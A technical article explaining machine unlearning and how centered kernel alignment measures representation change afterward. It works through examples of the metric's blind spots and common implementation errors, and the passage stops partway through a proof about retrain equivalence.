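# Centered kernel alignment as a measure of representation change after machine unlearning, and its limits as a guide to downstream quality

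## Unlearning, internal features and the three questions asked of them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data, without retraining it from scratch. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two models' internal features are. It is 1 when both models arrange the same inputs in the same geometry, and it falls toward 0 as the arrangements diverge. Researchers use CKA to see how unlearning changed a model's internal features, but the score doesn't directly measure whether the model is still good for other work.

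Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget chosen data quickly and completely. Privacy law drove most of the early research. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Researchers have since extended the term to removing copyrighted books, artistic styles, planted backdoors and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

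The forget set is the training data to remove, and the retain set is the rest. The original model is trained on both. The retrained model starts from new random weights and is trained only on the retain set, so the forget set cannot have influenced it. Retraining is the usual gold standard for this reason, but repeating it for every deletion request takes too much compute for large models. The unlearned model comes from adjusting the original model's weights, which takes less compute and is meant to approximate the result of retraining.

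A common formal definition makes "near" precise. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the examples), so the definition compares probabilities over possible final weights. For every set $R$ of such weights,

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

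and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is exact: nobody could tell its results from those of retraining. Larger values give approximate unlearning. Testing the inequality directly would take many runs of both procedures, so in practice evaluators settle for simpler measures, above all forget accuracy and retain accuracy, the share of correct answers on each kind of data.

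Under this definition, a model can forget an example and still classify it correctly. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The retrained model still classified about 81% of them correctly because it had learned the class from other images. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model never learns to predict that label, so its forget accuracy is zero. Much of the work on the features of unlearned image classifiers removes whole classes, so it often treats a forget accuracy of zero as success.

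### How a network can forget in its answers alone

An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called its features or representation (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common small network). The head is a single linear layer with one list of weights per class. It scores each class by multiplying each feature by the matching weight, summing the results and adding a constant, then predicts the class with the highest score.

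Suppose an encoder produces only two features, and its head uses the weights (3, 1) for cat, (1, 3) for dog and (−2, −2) for truck, with all constants at zero. To make the network forget cats, an engineer changes only the constant for cat, from 0 to −20.

| Image | Features, before and after | Scores before (cat, dog, truck) | Scores after (cat, dog, truck) | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | 10, 6, −8 | −10, 6, −8 | Dog |
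| Dog | (1, 3) | 6, 10, −8 | −14, 10, −8 | Dog |
| Truck | (−2, −2) | −8, −8, 8 | −28, −8, 8 | Truck |

Forget accuracy drops from 100% to zero and retain accuracy stays at 100%. The encoder has not changed, so the features of the cat image are still (3, 1), and CKA between the two models' features is exactly 1. Adding 20 back to the constant restores the cat classifier.

The same trick works on real networks. Golatkar and colleagues included a baseline called "Hiding", which deletes the forgotten class's row from the head and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, Hiding gave 100% error on the forget set, 0% on the retain set and 21.0% on the test set. By these measures it was as good as retraining, the gold standard, which gave 100%, 0% and 21.1%.

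Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, went further and ran established unlearning methods on the head alone, with the encoder frozen. With random labeling, which trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set, accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell to zero while retain accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.9% they got by updating the whole network. Most of the other methods behaved similarly, though one feature-projection method failed to forget three classes at once, whether it updated the head or the whole network. They also proved, for an idealized network whose classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters, that a loss penalizing correct answers on the forget set turns the forgotten class's weights to point directly away from its cluster. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, so it shows that a method can take the shortcut of changing only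 the head, but not how much a method that can update the whole network will rely on it.

### The unlearning methods

The goals of many methods are defined in terms of the network's answers, so they do not rule out the shortcut. Three such methods are pseudo-labeling, from *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024); SalUn, from *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023); and SCRUB, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023). *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) compared these three with DUCK, contrastive unlearning and SCAR, whose goals do concern the features. In the table, fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.

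| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training in reverse on the forget set, raising the loss there instead of lowering it |
| Random labeling | Fine-tunes on the forget set with randomly chosen labels |
| Pseudo-labeling | Fine-tunes each forget example toward the remaining class that the original model finds most likely |
| SalUn | Finds the weights that matter most to the forget set and updates only those, usually with random labels |
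| SCRUB | Trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set |
| SCAR | Moves forget-set features toward the nearest wrong class while holding the model's behavior on other data steady |
| DUCK | Moves each forget example's features toward the center of the nearest wrong class |
| Contrastive unlearning | Uses a contrastive loss to separate forget-set features from retain-set features |
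| Amnesiac | Retrains briefly on random labels for the forget set, or subtracts stored weight updates that came from it |
| UNSIR | Damages the forgotten class with noise built to maximize error, then repairs the model on retain data |
| SSD (selective synaptic dampening) | Shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole |
| Negative preference optimization | Makes a language model's forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, with a push that fades as they become rare |

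### Looking inside the model

If changing one number in the classification head can produce a perfect forget accuracy, evaluators have to examine the features themselves. Two simple tools do this with the encoder frozen.

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features. If it classifies well, the features contain the information it needs in a form that a single linear layer can use. Gao and colleagues trained their probe on the retain and forget sets together. After random labeling had reduced accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to zero, the probe classified 92.5% of that class's images correctly, compared with 94.0% for the original model.

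k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) accuracy involves no training. Each test image takes the majority label of the k labeled images whose features lie closest to its own, and the score is the share of test images that get the right label this way. Kim and colleagues used five neighbors and cosine distance, with 80% of each dataset as the labeled pool and the other 20% as the test.

Either tool tests forgetting when its labels come from the forgotten class. If the labels come from a task that played no part in the unlearning, such as identifying flower species, it measures how useful the features still are.

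### Three questions

The question of whether the features are "right" after unlearning can mean any of three things, and evaluators often use a single similarity score to answer all of them.

*How much did the features change?* A change in the features of the same inputs is usually called representation drift, whether or not performance on any task suffers. CKA measures drift directly, but retraining without the deleted data also changes features, so the amount of drift is not good or bad in itself. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) explains that comparison with the original model shows how much has changed, while comparison with retrained models shows whether the change is of the kind that leaving out the data would have caused. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a simple case in which, after an arbitrarily small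 share of the data is deleted, the retrained model no longer uses a shortcut and instead learns a feature that the original model never had. Erasing features from the original model could not produce that new feature.

*Is the forgotten information gone?* The answer depends on what "gone" means, because a probe can recognize a class from the features of a network that never saw it. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a probe on the retrained CIFAR-10 model classified 77% of the missing class correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figure for a single missing class was 85%, higher than the original model's 75%. The retrained encoder had learned edges, textures and shapes from the other classes, and these were enough to pick out the missing class once the probe had labeled examples of it. A high probe score on an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence of a leftover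 trace unless it is compared with the retrained model's score.

Researchers disagree about what unlearning should aim for. Yong and colleagues and Dolgova and colleagues aim to match the retrained model. Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the retrained model's as progress, and a version of UNSIR that ties the head's weights to the average features of each class brought their probe's score on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class down to 31%. Under the formal definition, the retrained model is the better target, since a model that never saw the data would score well above 31%. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model may reasonably prefer the lower score. However, Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained model's high score to the transferability of its features, meaning their usefulness for things they were not trained on, so a method that goes far below that score is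 likely to lose some of that usefulness.

*Do the features still serve other tasks?* This question concerns downstream quality, which can be determined only by measuring performance on those tasks. Dolgova and colleagues used eight different methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, then froze each encoder and trained a fresh head to recognize flower species in the Flowers-102 dataset. The original model reached 89.7% accuracy and the retrained model 90.3%, so leaving out a fifth of the training data did not reduce accuracy on flowers. SalUn reached 80.4% and random labeling 75.5%. Most of the eight methods had done well on the standard output measures.

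The three questions can have different answers for the same method. In that experiment, influence unlearning, which estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and subtracts it, scored 89.7% on flowers, as good as the original model, and left the features very close to the original's. But when Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retain set and half of the forget set, the model grouped with the original, apart from the other methods. This suggests that the forgotten classes were still easy to recover and that the features had kept most of the information about them.

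Downstream quality is the main concern because people reuse encoders. As Kim and colleagues point out, large models trained on web images are used in many applications, and whoever handles a deletion request may never see most of them. Forget accuracy and retain accuracy are both measured on the model's original task, so neither would have revealed the ten points that SalUn lost on flowers.

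## What CKA computes, with a worked example

CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Comparing the models' features one by one doesn't work, because the 17th feature of one network may not correspond to the 17th feature of another. Two training runs can learn the same distinctions and store them in different features, and the two networks may have different numbers of features.

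Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made CKA a standard tool for comparing neural networks. They point out that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976, and neuroscientists use similar matrices of pairwise similarities to compare brain areas. In unlearning, Kim and colleagues apply CKA to the encoder's output features, comparing the unlearned model with both the original and the retrained model.

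### From features to a score

CKA compares two models' features on the same $n$ inputs. The first model's features form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per feature, and the second model's features form a matrix $Y$ in the same way. The inputs must be in the same order in both matrices, but the number of columns can differ.

In this example, a model represents four photographs with two features. The first separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates day from night. An engineer then deletes the second feature.

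| Photograph | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| Animal by day | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Animal by night | (3, −1) | 3 |
| Vehicle by day | (−3, 1) | −3 |
| Vehicle by night | (−3, −1) | −3 |

**Centering** subtracts from each feature's column its average over the inputs. This removes offsets that all inputs share, since they do not help to tell the inputs apart. The columns here already average zero, so centering changes nothing.

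**Form the Gram matrices.** These are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the features of inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average, and negative when they lie in opposite directions. For the four photographs,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&-8&-10\\8&10&-10&-8\\-8&-10&10&8\\-10&-8&8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}9&9&-9&-9\\9&9&-9&-9\\-9&-9&9&9\\-9&-9&9&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

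The **inner product** of $K$ and $L$, written $\langle K,L\rangle$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is 1,296 here. Dividing it by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. In the linear version used here, HSIC is zero exactly when no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other.

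**Normalize.** HSIC depends on the size of the features: doubling all of one model's features makes it four times as large. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the size of each Gram matrix:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle}\sqrt{\langle L,L\rangle}}.$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each read as a list of $n^2$ numbers. Like any cosine, it is at most 1, and it can't be negative because Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues.

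For the photographs, $\langle K,K\rangle$ is 1,312 and $\langle L,L\rangle$ is 1,296, so CKA is $1296/\sqrt{1312\times1296}$, or about 0.994.

The model has entirely lost one of its two distinctions, the one between day and night, even though a score of 0.994 looks like almost no change. Before the deletion, a linear probe could correctly label every photograph as day or night from the sign of the second feature. Afterward, the two animal photographs have identical features, as do the two vehicle photographs, so any classifier must give both photographs in each pair the same answer and get one wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

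The "kernel" in CKA is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. The linear kernel is the dot product. A common alternative, the RBF kernel, depends on the distance between two inputs and can put more weight on small distances. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default.

### The same score computed from the features

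Linear CKA also has a form that never builds the Gram matrices. For centered $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two forms agree because the trace of a product of matrices (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same when the first factor moves to the end:

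$$\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2.$$

While the left side compares inputs with each other, the right side compares the features of $X$ with those of $Y$ by taking the dot product of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$, squaring each product and adding the squares. In the example, $X^\top X$ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $Y^\top Y$ is 36, and $Y^\top X$ is (36, 0). The score is $36^2/(\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\times36)$, which is again 0.994.

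The choice of form depends on the numbers of inputs and features. With 10,000 inputs and 512 features, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while $Y^\top X$ has about 262,000. When there are more features than inputs, the Gram form takes less memory.

### Why high-variance directions dominate

The deletion barely registered because the day-and-night feature varied less than the other one. Principal components make this exact. Each component is a direction in feature space, and the inputs' positions along it form a list of $n$ numbers. Write $u_i$ for that list in the first model, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ for the component's variance multiplied by $n-1$. Write $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the same quantities in the second model. Then $K=\sum_i\lambda_i u_iu_i^\top$ and $L=\sum_j\mu_j v_jv_j^\top$, and substituting these into the definition gives

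$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The term $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is 1 when two components vary across the inputs in the same way and 0 when they are uncorrelated. CKA sums these terms over all pairs of components, weighting each by the product of the two components' variances. When a component is the same in both models, its weight is its variance squared, so low-variance components count for less than their share of the variance.

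In the photograph example the two components have $\lambda$ equal to 36 and 4. The second holds 10% of the variance, but only 16 of the 1,312 units in $\langle K,K\rangle$, or 1.2%. In general, deleting component $k$ and leaving the rest alone gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Under this formula, deleting a direction that carried only noise lowers CKA by the same amount as deleting one that a downstream task depended on, if their variances are equal.

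The weighting affects CKA in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. In the last layer before the classification head, which has 64 features, the networks shared only about ten directions, mostly those with the most variance. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes. CKA between such networks mostly reflects these shared directions.

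In the extreme case, one component holds nearly all the variance in both representations. The sums then reduce to a single term, and CKA is close to $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$, the squared agreement of the two top components. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that very wide or very deep networks often have long runs of such layers. CKA between any two layers in a run was very high, and removing the top component eliminated most of the similarity. An auditor who compares such layers is effectively comparing only their top components.

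### What CKA ignores, and what it does not

CKA does not change when someone rotates either model's features. A rotation (or reflection) multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the Gram matrix stays the same:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top.$$

Reordering the features is a special case, so CKA doesn't depend on which neuron holds which feature. Uniform scaling has no effect either, because multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies $K$ by $c^2$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator of CKA. Adding a constant to a feature also has no effect, because centering removes it.

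Applying the same rotation to every feature vector leaves CKA at 1.0, so a score of 1.0 does not show that the features are the same. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), which studies unlearning in models that handle both images and text, therefore overstates what a CKA of 1.0 means when it says that the representations "are unchanged". This matters when reusing an old classification head, because a head trained on the original features will usually fail on rotated ones.

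Other invertible linear maps do change the score. Multiplying $X$ by an invertible matrix $A$ gives the Gram matrix $XAA^\top X^\top$, which in general is a multiple of $XX^\top$ only when $AA^\top$ is a multiple of the identity. This condition fails when $A$ stretches one feature more than another.

Suppose that the engineer keeps both features of the four photographs but multiplies the second by 10. The features become (3, 10), (3, −10), (−3, 10) and (−3, −10). Calling this matrix $Z$, the diagonal of $Z^\top Z$ is 36 and 400, and the diagonal of $Z^\top X$ is 36 and 40. Then

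$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{36^2+40^2}{\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+400^2}}=\frac{2896}{36.22\times401.62}\approx0.199.$$

The new features keep all the information in the old ones. A linear probe can still distinguish animals from vehicles by the sign of the first feature, and another can still distinguish day from night by the sign of the second, both with perfect accuracy. More generally, any linear classifier that worked on the old features works on the new ones after its second weight is divided by 10.

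| Change to the second feature | CKA with the original | Probe for animal or vehicle | Probe for day or night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted | 0.994 | 100% | 50% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.199 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who ranked the two edits by CKA would conclude that the harmless one did far more damage.

The low score still reflects a real change. In the original features, the nearest neighbor of the animal by day is the animal by night, at a distance of 2, while the vehicle by day is 6 away. After the stretch, the animal by night is 20 away, while the vehicle by day is still 6 away. With k = 1 and the other three photographs as the labeled pool, k-NN accuracy falls from 100% to zero for telling animals from vehicles, and rises from zero to 100% for telling day from night. Whether the change matters therefore depends on how people use the features. It would ruin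 an image search for similar animals, but it would not affect a new linear head, provided its training does not penalize large weights.

#### Why not ignore every invertible map?

One reasonable argument for a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If a layer's features are transformed by $A$, multiplying the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Raghu and colleagues made this argument in 2017 for an earlier measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two representations that correlate most strongly, regardless of how much variance those directions hold.

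Kornblith and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many features as inputs, and the inputs' feature vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns one model's feature matrix exactly into the other's. A measure that is unaffected by such maps must then give every pair of models the same score. This is a practical problem for audits of unlearning because ResNet-18 has 512 features, and an auditor may have only a few hundred images from the forget set.

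They also reply that variance is meaningful. Gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first, so two networks whose features differ only by a stretch can behave differently when trained further. Networks trained from different starting weights also develop similar high-variance components, which suggests that they reflect the data rather than chance.

These are good reasons to prefer CKA for comparing networks in general, but they do not make it a measure of the information a linear probe can extract. Invertible linear transformations of a representation can change CKA but do not affect a probe with no penalty on its weights, so the two measures can disagree by definition.

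### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA on ten networks with the same ten-layer design, which they trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They left out the final layer of class scores, and for every other layer of one network they looked for the most similar layer in another. Under a good measure, the most similar layer should be the one in the same position, since it does the same job.

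| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 80.6% to 99.3%, depending on the kernel's width |
| Linear regression of one layer's features on the other's | 45.4% |
| HSIC, which is CKA without the normalization | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The gap between HSIC and CKA is the effect of normalization. Without it, a layer with large activations can get a high similarity score with any other layer. CCA has a different problem. It weights every direction equally, so the many low-variance directions that differ by chance can outweigh the few that the networks share.

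The result did not fully hold for transformers, the design behind today's language models. The same researchers trained ten translation models and used each similarity measure to match the 12 sublayers of their encoders. Linear CKA matched them correctly between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the features were read. At the point where it scored 73.6%, one version of CCA scored 95.2% and CKA with a well-chosen RBF kernel scored 98.1%. So the evidence that linear CKA outperforms its rivals is strong for small image classifiers but weak for language models.

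The test is relevant to unlearning because the retrained model starts from new random weights, so comparisons with it need a measure that can identify the same representation across training runs. Linear CKA can do that. But the test only involves picking the most similar of several quite different layers. It does not show whether a fall from 1.00 to 0.97 is important, or whether a network with a higher score is more useful than one with a lower score.

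In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues did compare CKA with probe accuracy, using networks made deeper by repeating layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the network with eight times the depth was less accurate than the shallowest one (91.3% against 93.9%). CKA showed that more than half of the deepest network's layers had nearly the same representation as its last layer. Consistent with this, the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA and probes can therefore give matching results, at least when the effect is this large.

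### Why small changes barely register

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, so it changes little when that angle is small. It is 0.99 at 8 degrees and 0.95 at 18 degrees.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, turned this into a bound. Write the two centered Gram matrices as long lists $a$ and $b$, and let

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

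be the relative change from one to the other, assumed to be less than 1. Rescale both lists to length 1, giving $u=a/\lVert a\rVert$ and $v=b/\lVert b\rVert$, so that CKA is $u\cdot v$. The distance between $u$ and $v$ has two sources, the change in the list itself and the change in its length:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert\le\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}+\frac{\bigl|\lVert b\rVert-\lVert a\rVert\bigr|}{\lVert a\rVert}\le2\varepsilon.$$

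The last step holds because two lists cannot differ in length by more than the distance between them. Since $u$ and $v$ have length 1, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\,u\cdot v$, and therefore

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}=\tfrac12\lVert u-v\rVert^2\le2\varepsilon^2.$$

The square is what matters. If the Gram matrix changes by 5%, CKA can fall by at most 0.005.

A little geometry gives a tighter limit. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the shortest distance from $a$ to the line through $b$ is $\lVert a\rVert\sin\theta$. The distance from $a$ to $b$ itself cannot be smaller than that, so $\sin\theta\le\varepsilon$ and

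$$\mathrm{CKA}=\cos\theta\ge\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

For small changes, this bound allows CKA to fall by only about $\varepsilon^2/2$, a quarter of what the first bound allows. Removing the day-and-night feature reached the bound exactly. It changed the Gram matrix by 11% and lowered CKA by 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities on real models in a study that aimed to detect whether one language model derives from another. They recorded how each model's attention shifts when a single word in a prompt changes, and used CKA to compare these patterns across 60 pairs of prompts. CKA is calculated the same way for attention patterns as for ordinary features. The table compares fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B itself.

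| Fine-tuned model | Change in Gram matrix ($\varepsilon$) | Fall in CKA | Limit from $2\varepsilon^2$ | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 7.8% | 0.0015 | 0.0121 | 0.0030 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 16.3% | 0.0110 | 0.0528 | 0.0133 |
| Llemma-7B | 17.7% | 0.0144 | 0.0627 | 0.0158 |

After training on a further 700 billion tokens, Llemma-7B still had a CKA of 0.986 with Llama-2-7B. This stability is useful to Zhang and colleagues, who want a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning, but it is a weakness when checking whether unlearning has damaged a model.

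Under the tighter limit, a published CKA of 0.99 means that the Gram matrix changed by at least 14%, and a CKA of 0.95 means at least 31%. A high CKA does not guarantee that the change was small. For example, doubling every feature makes the Gram matrix four times as large but leaves CKA at 1.

Mild stretching also barely changes CKA. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an unlearning method that removes a class's direction from the features, proves that CKA stays near 1 when no feature stretches much more than another. Under the tighter limit, CKA stays above 0.994 if the stretches differ by no more than 5%. The low score in the photograph example required a tenfold stretch.

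*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reaches a similar result starting from the features. If the features change from $X$ to $X+E$, the terms proportional to $E$ appear equally in the numerator and denominator of CKA and cancel, so the score falls only with the square of $E$. Usama and Chang also gave language models different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and compared the features with those from the same queries without a prompt. Averaged over 14 models, safety instructions pushed CKA below 0.95 in only 7.3% of layers, about the same as prompts with almost no content (4.9%). But a linear probe could tell which category of prompt the model had received with more than 85% accuracy at every layer of all 14 models, including layers where CKA had hardly changed.

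### Errors in printed formulas, and checks for code

Many people copy the formula for CKA from a paper into their own code, and two mistakes are easy to make.

One mistake is to leave out the centering. Kornblith and colleagues state early in their paper that $X$ and $Y$ are already centered, but they don't repeat the condition when they give the feature form, so anyone who copies only the formula will miss it. Le and colleagues print the Gram form with plain $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ in both the main text and the supplement. *One Modality to Forget Them All* prints the feature form and describes $X$ and $Y$ only as activation matrices.

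Skipping the centering step can cause a large error. Adding 10 to the first feature of all four photographs, in both the original model and the one with the stretched second feature, leaves the correct score at 0.199, but the formula without centering gives 0.743. With 100 instead of 10, it gives more than 0.9999. Features in image classifiers often have large averages because many networks set all negative values to zero before the final layer. The error is largest when an auditor compares models on a forgotten class, or on any other single class, because images from one class have much of their features in common.

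A misprint in a formula doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Le and colleagues report a CKA of 0.26 between the original and retrained models on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, which is so low that it would be hard to get without centering. *One Modality to Forget Them All* reports debiased CKA, a version corrected for small samples, so its scores do not come from the formula it prints.

The other mistake is to omit the square root. The HSIC form has an explicit root in the denominator. The feature form doesn't need one because the Frobenius norm already includes it, which is why only the numerator is squared. Dropping the root from the HSIC form, or squaring the norms in the feature form's denominator, gives a number that depends on the scale of the features. Without the root in the HSIC form, the original photograph features compared with themselves score 0.007 instead of 1.

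A few quick tests catch these errors and some others:

- Compare a feature matrix with itself. The score should be 1. This catches a missing square root but not missing centering, since the uncentered formula also gives 1.
- Add a large constant to one feature in one of the two models. The score should not change. If it does, the code isn't centering.
- Rotate one model's features at random and multiply them all by 7. Again the score should not change.
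- Compute the score in both the Gram form and the feature form. They should agree except for rounding.
- Run the four photographs. Setting the second feature to zero should give 0.9939, and multiplying it by 10 should give 0.1991. Code that subtracts each input's average, instead of each feature's, gives 0.9 on the first of these.
- Shuffle the rows of both matrices in the same way, and the score should stay the same. Then shuffle only one of them, and it should usually fall. A data loader that shuffles the images separately for each model makes the second kind of error silently, and two identical models then look different.

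If shuffling the rows of one matrix leaves the score high, the cause may be too small a sample rather than a bug in the code. Ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated representations when there are few inputs and many features, and debiased CKA corrects for this.

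## Choosing the reference model, the inputs and the layer

A CKA score after unlearning depends on which model is compared with the unlearned one, which inputs are run through both, and which layer is read. Two audits that differ in these choices can report very different scores for the same unlearned model, and both can be correct because they measure different things.

### The reference model

Comparing the unlearned model with the original is easy, since the auditor already has both, but it shows only how far the features moved, not in which direction. Suppose the original model has a CKA of 0.9 with both the unlearned model and the retrained model. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so each of these two models is about 26 degrees from the original. The CKA between them is 1 if they moved in the same direction, but only 0.62 if they moved in opposite directions, which puts them 52 degrees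 apart.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one fills this gap. Yong and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 and computed each model's average CKA with ten retrained models.

| Model compared with the ten retrained models | CKA on the forget set | CKA on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 |

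SCRUB reduced forget accuracy to zero and kept retain accuracy at 99%, but on both sets of inputs its features ended up further from the retrained models' than the original model's had been. A comparison with the original alone would have shown that SCRUB changed the features, but not that it moved them away from the retrained models'. A CKA of 0.517 with the retrained models means little without the first row of the table, where the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.580.

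The main argument for using a retrained model as the reference is that it defines the correct result of unlearning. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining. They give the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model should still be good at mathematics only if a model trained without those solutions would be. No test of the unlearned model alone can determine how good it should be at mathematics or what its features should look like.

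Auditors can also use a retrained model to test their evaluation method. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models, despite the compute they require, to test whether an evaluation can miss a deletion that took place. The table allows a similar check on CKA. On the retain set, the original model scores 0.916 and another retrained model 0.926, so CKA barely distinguishes a model that was trained on the forget set from one that was not. On the forget set, the two scores differ by 0.22.

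The most obvious argument against using a retrained model as the reference is that retraining takes a lot of computation. An auditor who could easily retrain would have little need for unlearning, and one retrained model may not be enough, because retrained models differ from each other. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) therefore proposes a test of statistical dependence that uses only the unlearned model's outputs and requires no further training. However, the test doesn't supply features to compare with those of the unlearned model.

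### Can unlearning reach the retrained model at all?

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They consider "local" methods, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Developers usually train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. They show that without information about this order, a local method cannot, in general, make every model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

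Their proof concerns linear regression. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $F$ the matrix of $k$ forget-set inputs, $y$ their labels and $\eta$ the step size. Gradient ascent on the squared error updates the weights by

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}F^\top(F\theta_{t-1}-y).$$

Now take two models that learned the same data in different orders, and write $\Delta_t$ for the difference between their weights after $t$ steps. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the labels:

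$$\Delta_t=\Bigl(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}F^\top F\Bigr)\Delta_{t-1}.$$

At every step, the difference between the two models grows along the forget-set inputs. If it grows by 20% per step, a difference of 0.1 becomes 3.8 after 20 steps. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and at most one model's predictions can stay close to any single target.

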